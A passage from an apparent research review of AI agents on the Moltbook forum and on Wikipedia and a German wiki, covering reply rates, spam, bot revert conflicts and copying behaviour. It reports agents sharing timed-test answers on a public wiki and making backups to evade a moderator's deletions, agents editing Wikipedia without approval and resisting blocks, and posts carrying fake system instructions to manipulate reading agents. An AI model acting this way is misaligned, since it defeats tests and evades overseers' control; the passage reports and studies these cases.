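This growth rate falls with a post's age roughly as $t^{-1.23}$, so a ten-hour-old post gains comments about one-seventeenth as fast, in relative terms, as a one-hour-old post. Posts from each month between February and August followed nearly the same curve, which is close to the $1/t$ decay that earlier research found on Twitter. Among posts that received any comment in the 40-day sample, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds. A post that nobody notices at once is unlikely to be noticed later, which favours agents that post often.

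### Do the agents answer or influence one another?

Agents on Moltbook seldom write back to agents that write to them. Reciprocity, the share of connections that run in both directions, was about 1% according to Price and colleagues, 3.3% according to Zerhoudi and colleagues and 12.9% according to Li, Ma and colleagues. The studies defined it differently. For example, Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, while Li, Ma and colleagues also counted replies to comments. All three figures are below the 30 to 60% that *Form Without Function* gives for human communities. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook directly with Reddit and also found that exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way, and that its communities were more similar to one another in content than Reddit's.

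Most threads are flat, meaning that no comment has a reply. This was true of 85.6% of the threads with comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) reports that only about 5.7% of comments answered another comment. But a typical thread had two commenters, which leaves little room for a discussion, and Zerhoudi's crawler missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues examined discussions with at least 25 comments and found that only 13.2% were completely flat, but half went no more than three levels deep, and larger discussions grew wider rather than deeper.

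Agents might still learn from each other without replying. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They first divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. If agents learned from votes, the next ten posts should have been closer in meaning to the successful ones. They were no closer than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The researchers also compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on a post with its 20 posts afterwards, and found that the later ones were no more like the post it had commented on.

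The same study found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day and that posts remained varied. These tests measure the average meaning and wording of many posts, so they would miss a single consequential act, such as an agent installing software that a post recommends.

De Marzo and colleagues instead attribute the site's patterns to agents that follow majorities and favor popular content, as they do in laboratory studies of conformity. Both accounts could be right, because an agent may choose the busiest thread and then write what it would have written anyway.

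### Repeated posts and what cleaning removes

A large share of Moltbook posts are near-identical short formulas that accounts post to "mint" tokens, that is, to claim units of a cryptocurrency. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) started with 2,126,738 posts from the forum's first seven weeks and excluded 449,161 (21%) that came from five minting channels or from communities with fewer than one comment per twenty posts.

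Minting may have been more common than that. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that it made up 64.1% of posts in the general community, which would be about 41% of all posts on the site. But their weekly cryptocurrency shares for February and March range from 15% to 55%, so that total may be too high. Only 10% of the posts in their data carried a spam flag.

Researchers studying conversation have good reason to remove heavily repeated posts, but doing so also removes evidence of how far a forum has degraded. One public dataset, which *Interaction Theater* (2026) merges with two others, holds 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments and reportedly leaves out any post repeated more than 1,000 times. Such a rule would remove a message posted 5,000 times but keep one posted 900 times, along with templates that change a name or a number with each use. Any duplication rate calculated from the remaining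 posts is therefore too low, because the messages repeated most often are missing.

The rule also deletes the evidence of who was responsible. Five thousand copies could come from one account running a script or from 5,000 agents that each posted once. The two cases need different remedies, because a limit on posts per account would stop only the first.

Comments need the same caution. De Marzo and colleagues noticed posts with suspiciously regular comment totals, such as 505, 1,005 and 1,505, and found that a few automated accounts had filled them with repetitive text. They excluded posts where most comments were duplicates or where very few accounts had written them. These made up only 0.8% of posts but held roughly 10 million comments, about half of all those stored. Their results on how discussions grow and fade are therefore based only on the remaining comments.

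The totals depend heavily on how each team collected its data. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) has 232,497 posts up to 7 February. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged* has about 7.9 million up to 17 February, nearly twice as many as De Marzo's team found in eight months. Counts of posts or spam from different datasets therefore can't be compared without checking what each dataset includes.

### Malicious posts and two spam campaigns

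The most detailed study of harmful content is *When Agents Talk*. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then divided the harmful ones into three kinds.

| Label | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (pressure, false authority, appeals to fear) | 29,449 | 12.88% |
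| Toxic (insults, harassment, hate speech) | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands) | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, without a more specific label | 513 | 0.22% |

Together these make up 18.28% of the posts, but the model labelled most of those manipulative, which is its least reliable label. When experts checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often over that label, and 10a Labs warns that it may be applied too broadly. The finding on malicious posts is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the ones the model had flagged. *Form Without Function* used another classifier on posts and comments together and labelled 27.6% harmful and 7.2% malicious, which shows how much such figures depend on the method.

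10a Labs grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes. Some posts told agents to download a file of new "skills" from an unknown server, which could give the file's author lasting control over the agents' behavior. Others offered free access to a language model through a server that could read everything an agent sent. Others requested passwords, gave commands to run on the owner's computer, or were disguised as system messages ordering the reader to upvote or follow an account. Many appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and software tools, where an agent looking for advice would come across them.

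The classes differ in how many accounts posted them. The largest, a scam offering automated trading signals, had about 207 posts from two accounts. The second largest, predictions of civilisation's collapse, also came from two accounts. The third largest, links to cryptocurrency scams, had about 112 posts from 112 accounts.

Both spam campaigns took place on 31 January and came from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. The first consisted of 5,295 posts that offered "Karma for Karma" and declared "No more humans". After a test post in the early morning, thehackerman published 199 posts in one minute that afternoon, and Hackerclaw then published 4,999 in another minute. The second campaign consisted of 1,884 posts with a friendly greeting and a hidden passage that imitated system instructions to trick other agents into giving upvotes and follows.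 It ran in bursts over about four hours, with 1,018 posts in its busiest minute.

Neither campaign required an AI agent, since a short script can send the same text thousands of times. A few days later, Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA, a test meant to screen accounts before they post, but a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model. 10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to but did not test whether any of them obeyed.

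### A few operators or many separate agents?

The 7,179 posts in the two campaigns are 3% of all the posts 10a Labs collected and, if all of them counted as harmful, 17% of the harmful ones. In the larger *Form Without Function* sample, ten accounts out of 30,528 produced 20.5% of the harmful posts and comments. Six of the ten had almost the same proportion of harmful content, between 63% and 66%, so they may have shared an operator. A few accounts on each thread also produced the comment floods, which make up about half of the comments in De Marzo's data.

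The other 30,500 accounts were therefore responsible for around four-fifths of the harmful items. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the noise on the site is "distributed, not coordinated". They found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts that owners had used for confirmation were linked to only one agent each. In their view, a great many people each ran one cheap experiment, and together these filled the forum with empty posts.

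This would be a clear case of degradation without intent, but the X accounts are not enough to show that. Of these accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture, 71.1% had no description either, and the median number of followers was zero. One operator could open a hundred accounts to run a hundred agents, and the accounts would look like these. Wiz's figure of 88 agents per person suggests that some operators did something like this, although it includes many registered agents that never posted. Price and colleagues found a smaller example in 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, had names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, and posted in the same few communities.

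A few accounts clearly caused the most intense floods and about a fifth of the harmful content. The rest came from many accounts, but how many people ran them is uncertain. This uncertainty matters most for token minting, the largest body of repeated posts, where the available figures count posts rather than operators.

### Does Moltbook work like a human community?

De Marzo and colleagues emphasise Moltbook's similarities to human social networks. A few posts attract huge discussions while most attract almost none, a few communities hold most of the posts, and attention fades much as it does on Twitter. Li, Ma and colleagues likewise found tight clusters of agents joined by short chains of contacts, as in human networks. *Form Without Function* argues the opposite, that Moltbook has the features of a social network but lacks the social behaviour. It reports that 97.9% of agents never posted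 in a community that matched their profile, and that a travel community contained nothing about travel.

The two sides mostly measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues point out that lopsided distributions of this kind also turn up in financial markets and biological networks, so finding them on Moltbook is weak evidence of whether anybody gets something useful from the site. A forum where agents comment on whatever is at the top of the feed could produce them too. The agents also differ from people in one persistent way. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo's team tested and ruled out four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the standing of the author.

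The evidence that the forum lacks social function has weaknesses. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post or comment they answered, but their classifier was trained on human debates and may misread agents. Until March, the checklist in the agents' instructions had no step for reading replies to their own posts, so their absence from their own threads is poor evidence of what they are able to do. Four days of data after the step was added showed no improvement, but that is too short a period to settle the matter.

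Both sides also have to assume that they are studying agents. 10a Labs cites investigations that found a good deal of human writing in the feed, and an estimate that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts. De Marzo and colleagues reply that there was too much activity for people to have steered each interaction. That is a good reason to doubt that people typed the posts by hand, but it doesn't rule out scripts. *Form Without Function* reports that 26% of the gaps between actions by the hundred most active long-lasting accounts were shorter than a second. One account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a language model to read a post and write a considered reply.

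*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how far agents made their own decisions, and treats Moltbook as limited evidence of autonomy. This uncertainty most weakens claims about what agents want, such as those based on the many posts about consciousness or independence from humans, because an owner can ask an agent to write such posts. It matters less for claims about crowding, since 5,000 posts in a minute bury everything else no matter who sent them. Posting dropped after the checklist changed in March, which is the best sign that much of the activity was automatic, because people who wrote their own posts would have had little reason to follow a file meant for agents.

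## Do automated editors fight over wiki pages?

A wiki article has only one current version, so editors who want different text have to replace each other's work, whereas an agent on Moltbook can ignore posts it disagrees with. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002 and stores every version of every page, so researchers have a long record of bots editing the same text. In 2017 two teams studied that record and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

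### Counting reverts

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, using reverts as its measure of conflict. The researchers computed a hash of each version of a page, which is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. When a later version had the same hash as an earlier one, they counted its editor as having reverted whoever made the first edit after the earlier version. This method works in any language and doesn't require anyone to read the page.

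The team identified 1,549 bots and linked each to its human owner. Over the decade, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for human editors. The bot average was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years.

These averages are a poor measure of how prone the bots were to conflict, because bots edit far more than people do. Bots were usually less than 0.1% of an edition's editors, but by 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across the editions. Bots' edits were less likely than humans' edits to be reverts, and other editors were less likely to undo them. The gap between the Portuguese and German bots also disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each group edited. For a bot that ran throughout the decade, 105 reverts is less than one a month.

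The stronger evidence of fighting came from the order of the reverts. If editor $i$ reverted editor $j$ a total of $r_i$ times and $j$ reverted $i$ a total of $r_j$ times, then

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{|r_i - r_j|}{r_i + r_j}, \qquad \text{reciprocity} = \frac{\text{turning points}}{r_i + r_j - 1},$$

where a turning point is a revert by one editor followed by a revert by the other. Two bots that took strict turns for ten reverts would have an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 1. If one of them made all ten, the values would be 1 and 0. Pairs of bots tended towards the first pattern and pairs of people towards the second. Bots were also slower, with a typical gap of about a month between reverts, while people's gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues think bots are slow because they work through articles systematically and Wikipedia limits how often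 they may edit.

They concluded that bots meant to cooperate could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners built them separately and had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts concerned links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. Bots tended to revert the same articles most in every language, including those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, whereas people fought mostly over local subjects. In early 2013 many editions began to take these links from Wikidata, a shared database, and the team believed the conflict they had observed had ended by the time they published.

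### How a repair can look like a fight

A revert shows that a page has returned to an earlier state, but not why. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, began with examples of bot fights that the first team had given journalists. One was a dispute between Xqbot and DarknessBot over a page about Japan–United States relations.

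The page was a redirect, which holds no article and only sends readers to the article's current title. When somebody renames the article, an existing redirect still leads to the old title, which then redirects the reader again. Several bots repair these double redirects by pointing the first page straight at the article. The three competing titles differed only in punctuation. Title A had a hyphen, title B had a longer dash, and title C had the longer dash with spaces around it.

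| Date | Event | Where page A led afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | An editor renamed the article from A to B | A → B |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor renamed it from B to C | A → B → C |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot repaired the double redirect | A → C |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor changed the title back to B | A → C → B |
| The same day | DarknessBot repaired the double redirect | A → B |

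After the last edit, page A contained exactly the same text as before Xqbot edited it. Because the hashes match, a count of reverts includes this as a case of DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work. It also includes 24 more reverts from the same few minutes, because the article's other redirects needed the same repair. But both bots were running the same code to repair redirects. If anyone disagreed, it was the people who renamed the article, and even they seem to have been following a style guide that changed between 2008 and 2009.

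Links between language editions produced the same pattern on a larger scale. When an editor renamed an English article, bots updated the links to it in every other edition, and when someone restored the old name, the bots changed all those links back. Other reverts come from routine clerical work. One bot puts a notice on a page when an administrator locks it, and another removes the notice when the lock expires. On the page where people and bots report vandals to English Wikipedia's administrators, helper bots remove reports that administrators have handled. That page alone accounts for 54,946 reverts between bots.

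The largest apparent attack was also a clean-up. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. Articles in most language editions still carried their own lists of links to the other editions. Wikidata had made these lists redundant, and Addbot removed them with the approval of the communities concerned.

Shared maintenance may also explain the turn-taking that Tsvetkova and colleagues found, because they combined each pair of bots' interactions across all pages. If two bots both repair redirects, each will edit some pages after the other has. Their combined record can then look like a long, evenly matched conflict even if neither bot ever returned to a page to restore its own version.

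### How much of it was real conflict?

To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected every revert of one bot by another in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. They found 924,945, including 561,936 on articles. The article reverts made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' article edits in each language.

In 93.9% of the article reverts between bots, the same two bots had no further exchange on that page. Another 4.5% were part of exchanges in which the second bot answered once, and 1.5% were part of longer exchanges. The median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, and 138 days on English Wikipedia. This suggests that circumstances had changed since the original edit, because a bot in a fight would usually return sooner.

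The two researchers then sorted the reverts by purpose. Operators must program their bots to leave a short summary of each edit, so the researchers wrote more than 60 search patterns for these summaries and checked samples of the matching edits by hand. Repairs to redirects and language links made up 95.8% of the article reverts. About 3.5% were known fights, had the word "revert" in the summary or matched no pattern. The researchers used this group for their most cautious estimate, that at most 4% of the article reverts were real conflict. Within the group, 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of all article reverts, were part of repeated exchanges on one page and came within 180 days of the original edit.

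The lower estimate is probably a little too low. On English Wikipedia, fights the researchers had already identified made up 1.39% of the article reverts, or about 3,400, which is more than the filter left for all seven languages together. The filter misses known fights when the two bots met only once on a page or responded slowly. In each of the other languages, identified fights made up at most 0.03% of article reverts, but both researchers work mainly in English and acknowledge that they could not investigate other editions as closely.

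The 4% figure is correct only if every repair of a redirect or language link was harmless. About 16,500 of the language-link reverts were repeated and fairly quick. Some of those bots may have had incompatible rules for matching articles across languages, as the first team suspected when it pointed to differences in naming conventions between editions. If so, the true share of conflict would be higher, though still a small part of bots' work. If 4% of reverts are conflicts and reverts make up no more than 1% of bots' article edits, then at most one article edit in 2,500 is part of a fight between bots.

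The two datasets also cover different periods. The first ends around 2010, while the second includes the removal of old language links after Wikidata took over, which produced many reverts that would not prompt another revert. On English Wikipedia, the yearly number of bot-to-bot reverts on articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. The 93.9% figure therefore does not directly test what happened before 2010, but the redirect example dates from 2009 and shows that the original measure counted cooperation as conflict.

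Geiger and Halfaker had each taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. This gave them the knowledge to interpret the edits, but perhaps also a reason to think well of the site's bots. They published their data, code and samples of the edits so others could check the classification.

### Opposed rules and a software bug

Some of the fights were real, including one between Mathbot and FrescoBot that lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot, which tidied links across Wikipedia, removed the duplicate names, and Mathbot put them back at its next daily update. Readers would have seen no difference between the versions.

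The number of reverts in this fight is slightly unclear because Geiger and Halfaker describe their longest exchanges as 41 reverts by each bot in one passage and as a sequence of 41 reverts in another. A total of 41 is more plausible, since FrescoBot's schedule would have allowed it no more than about 30 visits in those two and a half years. The fight ended when somebody raised the problem on a discussion page and the developer fixed it. The developers did not disagree about how the links should look, and neither bot could detect that its edits kept being reverted.

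The fastest fight came from a bug in CyberBot II. In July 2016 the bot was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II removed it again. They exchanged 41 reverts in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, 35 on an article about the songwriter Rico Love, and 396 across 15 pages. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

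CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting references. A bot's edit summary records what its programmer expected it to do, so any study that sorts edits by their summaries can count a malfunction as routine maintenance. Checking samples by hand reduces this risk but would probably miss a rare bug.

A third dispute began after editors decided in August 2009 to rename the category for Super Nintendo games and instructed Cydebot to move the articles. An administrator forgot to remove an old instruction that sent articles in the other direction, and RussBot followed it. The bots moved the articles back and forth until RussBot's developer noticed and removed the old instruction.

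All three cases were miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' terms for failures between agents, because the people behind the bots had compatible goals. Mathbot was also part of a conflict of interests. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. Mathematics editors found these links useful for organising their work, but other editors ran bots that removed the links because they broke Wikipedia's guidelines. The editors argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that the public lists would follow the guidelines and the mathematicians would keep separate lists for themselves. Better software could not have settled the dispute, because the operators wanted different results.

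Later evidence suggests that a single faulty bot can do more harm than two bots fighting each other. Newcomb and Mangane studied four busy bots on English Wikipedia during the first three weeks of January 2019 in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*. They found no conflict between bots, and most reverts were routine, such as Cyberbot I repeatedly deleting and rewriting its own tables to update them. But RonBot wrongly put many footballers in a category for players with no declared position, and 87% of the edits it made on 7 January were soon reverted. Two or three days passed before its operator appeared to be working on a repair. The study sampled 10 or 20 edits at a time, so it could easily have missed a rare fight.

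### How Wikipedia approves bots

The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to post a public request before their bots edit articles. The request must state exactly what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial, during which people watch the bot's edits and comment. If the trial goes well, the group approves only that task, and a new task usually needs a new request. Removing language links was the 32nd task for which Addbot's operator sought approval.

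Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the bot. The bot edits from its own account, which must identify the operator, and the operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage. Without special permission, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task, and can block an unapproved bot on sight.

The policy also keeps bots away from most work that requires judgement. A bot may not correct spelling unsupervised, for example, because some apparent mistakes are quotations or names. The policy makes exceptions for tasks such as removing vandalism, where the community has accepted a certain error rate. Most approved bots therefore do jobs that have one agreed result, so they have little reason to undo each other's edits.

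These rules probably help explain why conflict was rare, but neither 2017 study compared Wikipedia with a similar site that lets bots edit without approval. Approval did not prevent the fights described above, which all involved approved bots. It seems to have mattered more once a fight had started, because editors knew whom to contact and that person was obliged to respond. Geiger and Halfaker report that in every conflict they examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem. That could still take a long time when readers couldn't see the damage, as with Mathbot. The first team blamed the lack of formal coordination between bot owners. The Mathbot case partly supports this, since nobody checked whether the two approved tasks were compatible.

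### Agents that edit without approval

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who review new pages recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents use. Its article on Long Bets was competent enough to pass a casual review. Once editors knew the account was an agent, they blocked it under the existing rule against unapproved bots.

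The argument continued on the account's discussion page, which blocked users can normally still edit. When an editor asked about its purpose, the agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. Before the block, an editor had silenced the agent by posting a string of characters meant to make Claude stop responding. Another editor now posted the same string, but it failed. The agent wrote a complaint that accused this editor of incivility and harassment and cited the relevant Wikipedia rules, then asked uninvolved editors to file it. After the agent lost access to the discussion page too, it continued on its blog and on Moltbook. The accused editor looked into why the string had failed and found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts.

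The agent may have chosen its articles itself, but its public protest may have been at least partly its operator's idea. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent wrote of its articles, "I chose them." Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) adds that the operator had told the agent to contribute to Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing, and that, by the agent's account, it made its edits without human approval. The operator also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

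On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings, and its use of home internet addresses made it harder to trace. It became inactive before editors blocked it. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) reports that OpenAI's agents also attempted edits in 2026 without the disclosure and approval that Wikipedia requires of bots.

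In the TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind cases, agents clashed with human editors, not with each other. The Wikipedian judged that TomWikiAssist had caused far more drama on its discussion page than damage to the encyclopedia. The two cases are therefore poor evidence that agents will start edit wars among themselves, but they show why arrangements that worked for scripted bots may work less well for agents.

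An operator can describe a bot's task before it runs, and others can check its edits against that description. TomWikiAssist had the broad aim of adding what was missing, and deciding what is missing from an encyclopedia takes judgement. Two agents with such an aim could disagree about emphasis, sources or whether an article should exist. There would be no faulty line of code to correct, and the dispute would resemble the argument over Mathbot's lists more than the one over duplicate names.

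Agents are also harder to recognise. The rules against automated editing draw attention to accounts that edit very fast or in very large numbers, but an agent can work at a person's pace. TomWikiAssist wrote on its blog that it had been "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian describes its speed and volume as similar to a human editor's. TomWikiAssist's prose exposed it, and that clue will become less reliable as models write better. Even a slow agent can edit without a break. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, who warns that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person who uses a language model.

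If editors don't know who runs an agent, they can't ask its developer to fix it. TomWikiAssist voluntarily named its operator, but editors couldn't be sure the name was correct, and Wikipedia's rules against exposing people's identities made it awkward to investigate. Editors could still block the account, but an unknown operator can open another.

Unlike Mathbot and FrescoBot, however, an agent can read a page's history, see that another editor has undone the same change several times, and ask why. Agents that did this would probably end a fight over link formatting after a few reverts. Whether they would give way in a dispute about content depends on what their operators want and how firmly the operators have instructed them to pursue it.

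Agents would also make the 2017 measure of conflict less useful. Matching hashes catches scripted bots because they tend to restore exactly the same text. An agent can remove another editor's point by rewriting the paragraph in new words each time, so no version of the page would match an earlier one. Geiger and Halfaker note that their method misses partial reverts. The main error among scripted bots was counting cooperation as conflict, but a count of exact reverts among agents could miss most of the conflict.

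## What happened when AI agents began writing on open wikis in 2026?

TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind each edited alone and clashed with human editors. In May and June 2026, thousands of agents wrote on one small wiki, DSEWiki, many of them to help one another. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes DSEWiki as a German-language site for programmers, about 25 years old, that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents used it to share answers to a timed test.

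### How the agents used the wiki

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) is the fullest analysis. (De Marzo and Garcia also worked on the eight-month study of Moltbook.) In each run of the test, one agent was placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and asked for a number from a public statistics site. After it answered, there was typically a pause of ten to ninety minutes and then a variation of the same question, for five or six rounds in all. The sandbox was then wiped, so the agent kept no memory of the run.

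Several runs received the same task at about the same time, but some were further along than others. An agent on its fourth question could write down its questions and answers so far, and an agent still on its second could read them and prepare. OpenAI hadn't meant the agents to write on the public internet, but the wiki accepted their edits.

The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes what followed. On 2 June a moderator noticed and removed lists of links on DSEWiki. On 16 June activity surged, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Three days into the surge, they detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies under names starting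 with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but there was a last burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July.

Four independent researchers reported the episode on 4 September. They had started looking for agents on the open web after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The network addresses were better evidence of a link to OpenAI than the account names, since anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the researchers also found visits from addresses associated with OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

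According to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), OpenAI first said that it had been transparent and had worked with third parties in good faith. It said it couldn't comment in detail on a report it hadn't had a chance to examine. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

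*OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that within days, other researchers had found traces of the same agents on more than twenty websites besides DSEWiki, including universities' link shorteners and a directory of software packages. Reuters judged that this behavior was in some respects "closer to spam" and was not hacking.

### How many edits were there?

Published totals range from about 13,000 to 18,000, mostly because they count different things.

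| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on all the sites the researchers examined |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DSEWiki |
| 14,591 | Stored revisions in the public data, covering 4,579 pages on four wikis |
| 13,661 | Those revisions without the accounts of known humans and edits with no username |
| 13,372 | Stored revisions on the largest of the four wikis |
| 5,929 | Edits by accounts that wrote at least once on a page about a test question |

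The press figure of 18,000 posts therefore covers more than one wiki. A gap of about 3,600 remains between the number of suspected edits on DSEWiki and the number of stored revisions on the largest wiki. The server's logs may list edits whose text did not survive, but this is only a guess.

The number of agents is less certain than the number of edits. Press reports give about 3,700 self-chosen names, and De Marzo and colleagues count 3,099 in the public data after their exclusions. But an agent could change its name during a run, and several agents could choose the same generic name. Simon also warns that these figures count names, not verified participants.

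Sharing test answers accounts for less than half of the agents' edits. Agents used only 1,201 of the 3,099 names to write on pages about test questions, and those names account for 43% of the edits. Agents used many of the other names to post links, including 753 used on the evening of 18 June to store links to a government data set. According to De Marzo and colleagues, these link posters had no test rounds, no deadlines and no other runs to help.

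### Copying whatever was in view

De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 names because the data show what an agent could have seen before each edit. An agent could look at the page itself and at a list of recent changes across the site, which the researchers call the feed. They examined how each newcomer chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message.

An agent could open a new page or add to an existing one. When it added to a page it hadn't edited before, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. A page that filled a fifth of those lines had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and the chance rose almost in proportion to the page's share, with a slope of 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportion.

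Pages with many recent edits also tend to have many authors, so the researchers tried to separate the effects of current visibility and past popularity, and found that visibility mattered much more. Among pages with similar numbers of authors, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, the chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few authors, then stayed flat up to fifty authors.

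The researchers simulated this rule to see whether it could explain how agents gathered on a few pages. Each simulated agent opens a new page with probability 0.26, the rate in the real data. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 lines in the feed at random and writes on that page. The edit returns the page to the top of the feed, which makes it more likely to be chosen again. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wikis. The model does not include a page's quality or subject, but it does use the real data for how many edits each agent made and how many pages each agent touched.

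Names followed a similar pattern. The agents built them from pieces such as Open, AI, Research, Helper and Scout, and only 6% of the pieces in use had never appeared in an earlier name. In the model for names, each newcomer combines three pieces, copying each from one of the last 30 names with probability 0.93 and otherwise inventing a new one. The model produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the data, and used the most common piece 477 times, compared with 432. These matches are weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose the 7% invention rate to fit those two numbers. The model also reproduced how often the other pieces occurred, which is stronger evidence.

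To study wording, the researchers examined 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round, or "deadline" and "horizon". The more often a form already appeared on a page, the more likely a newcomer was to use it, with slopes between 0.79 and 0.94. In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page while the other was more common in recent use elsewhere, and the newcomer followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, wording was fairly consistent within each page but varied between pages.

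### Can the first writer steer the rest?

The model for wording also shows how long an early lead lasts. If $\rho$ is the share of form A already on the page, a newcomer writes A with probability

$$P(A\mid\rho) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance of writing B when it contains only A. The researchers treat these as the agents' own habits, which copying does not remove. They estimated both numbers for each pair of forms, so this model has 34 fitted values. The paper, however, describes each of its models as having a single free parameter.

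Subtracting $\rho$ from both sides gives

$$P(A\mid\rho)-\rho = (\mu_A+\mu_B)\left(\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}-\rho\right).$$

The page therefore drifts back towards the mix that the agents would choose from habit, at a speed set by $\mu_A+\mu_B$. This sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, which agents had no habit of using, and 0.28 for capitalisation and number format. An early lead fades slowly in both cases, but more slowly for coined terms. If habit favours neither form and the first ten uses on a page are all A, the expected share of A by the hundredth use is still 91% for a coined term and 76% for capitalisation or number format.

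De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first, or writes while others are quiet, can set the convention for everyone who arrives later. An outsider could do this by editing the page that the next agents would read, without access to the models or their instructions. The agents were especially vulnerable because their population kept turning over. A typical name was active for two hours, so there were no long-standing members who remembered an earlier convention and could object.

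Shared tasks could explain part of the result, because agents working on the same task arrived at about the same time and had a good reason to look for the same page. If forty runs were working on an OECD question and ten on another, the OECD page would fill more of the feed and attract more newcomers, even if every agent chose its page by subject. Names could spread in the same way, and De Marzo and colleagues note that "OECD" was a common piece on 20 June. The wiki didn't log what agents read, so the data show that visible options predict the agents' choices, but not that agents chose them because they were visible. Coined terms are the best evidence of copying, since a newcomer would be less likely to come up with the same term by itself.

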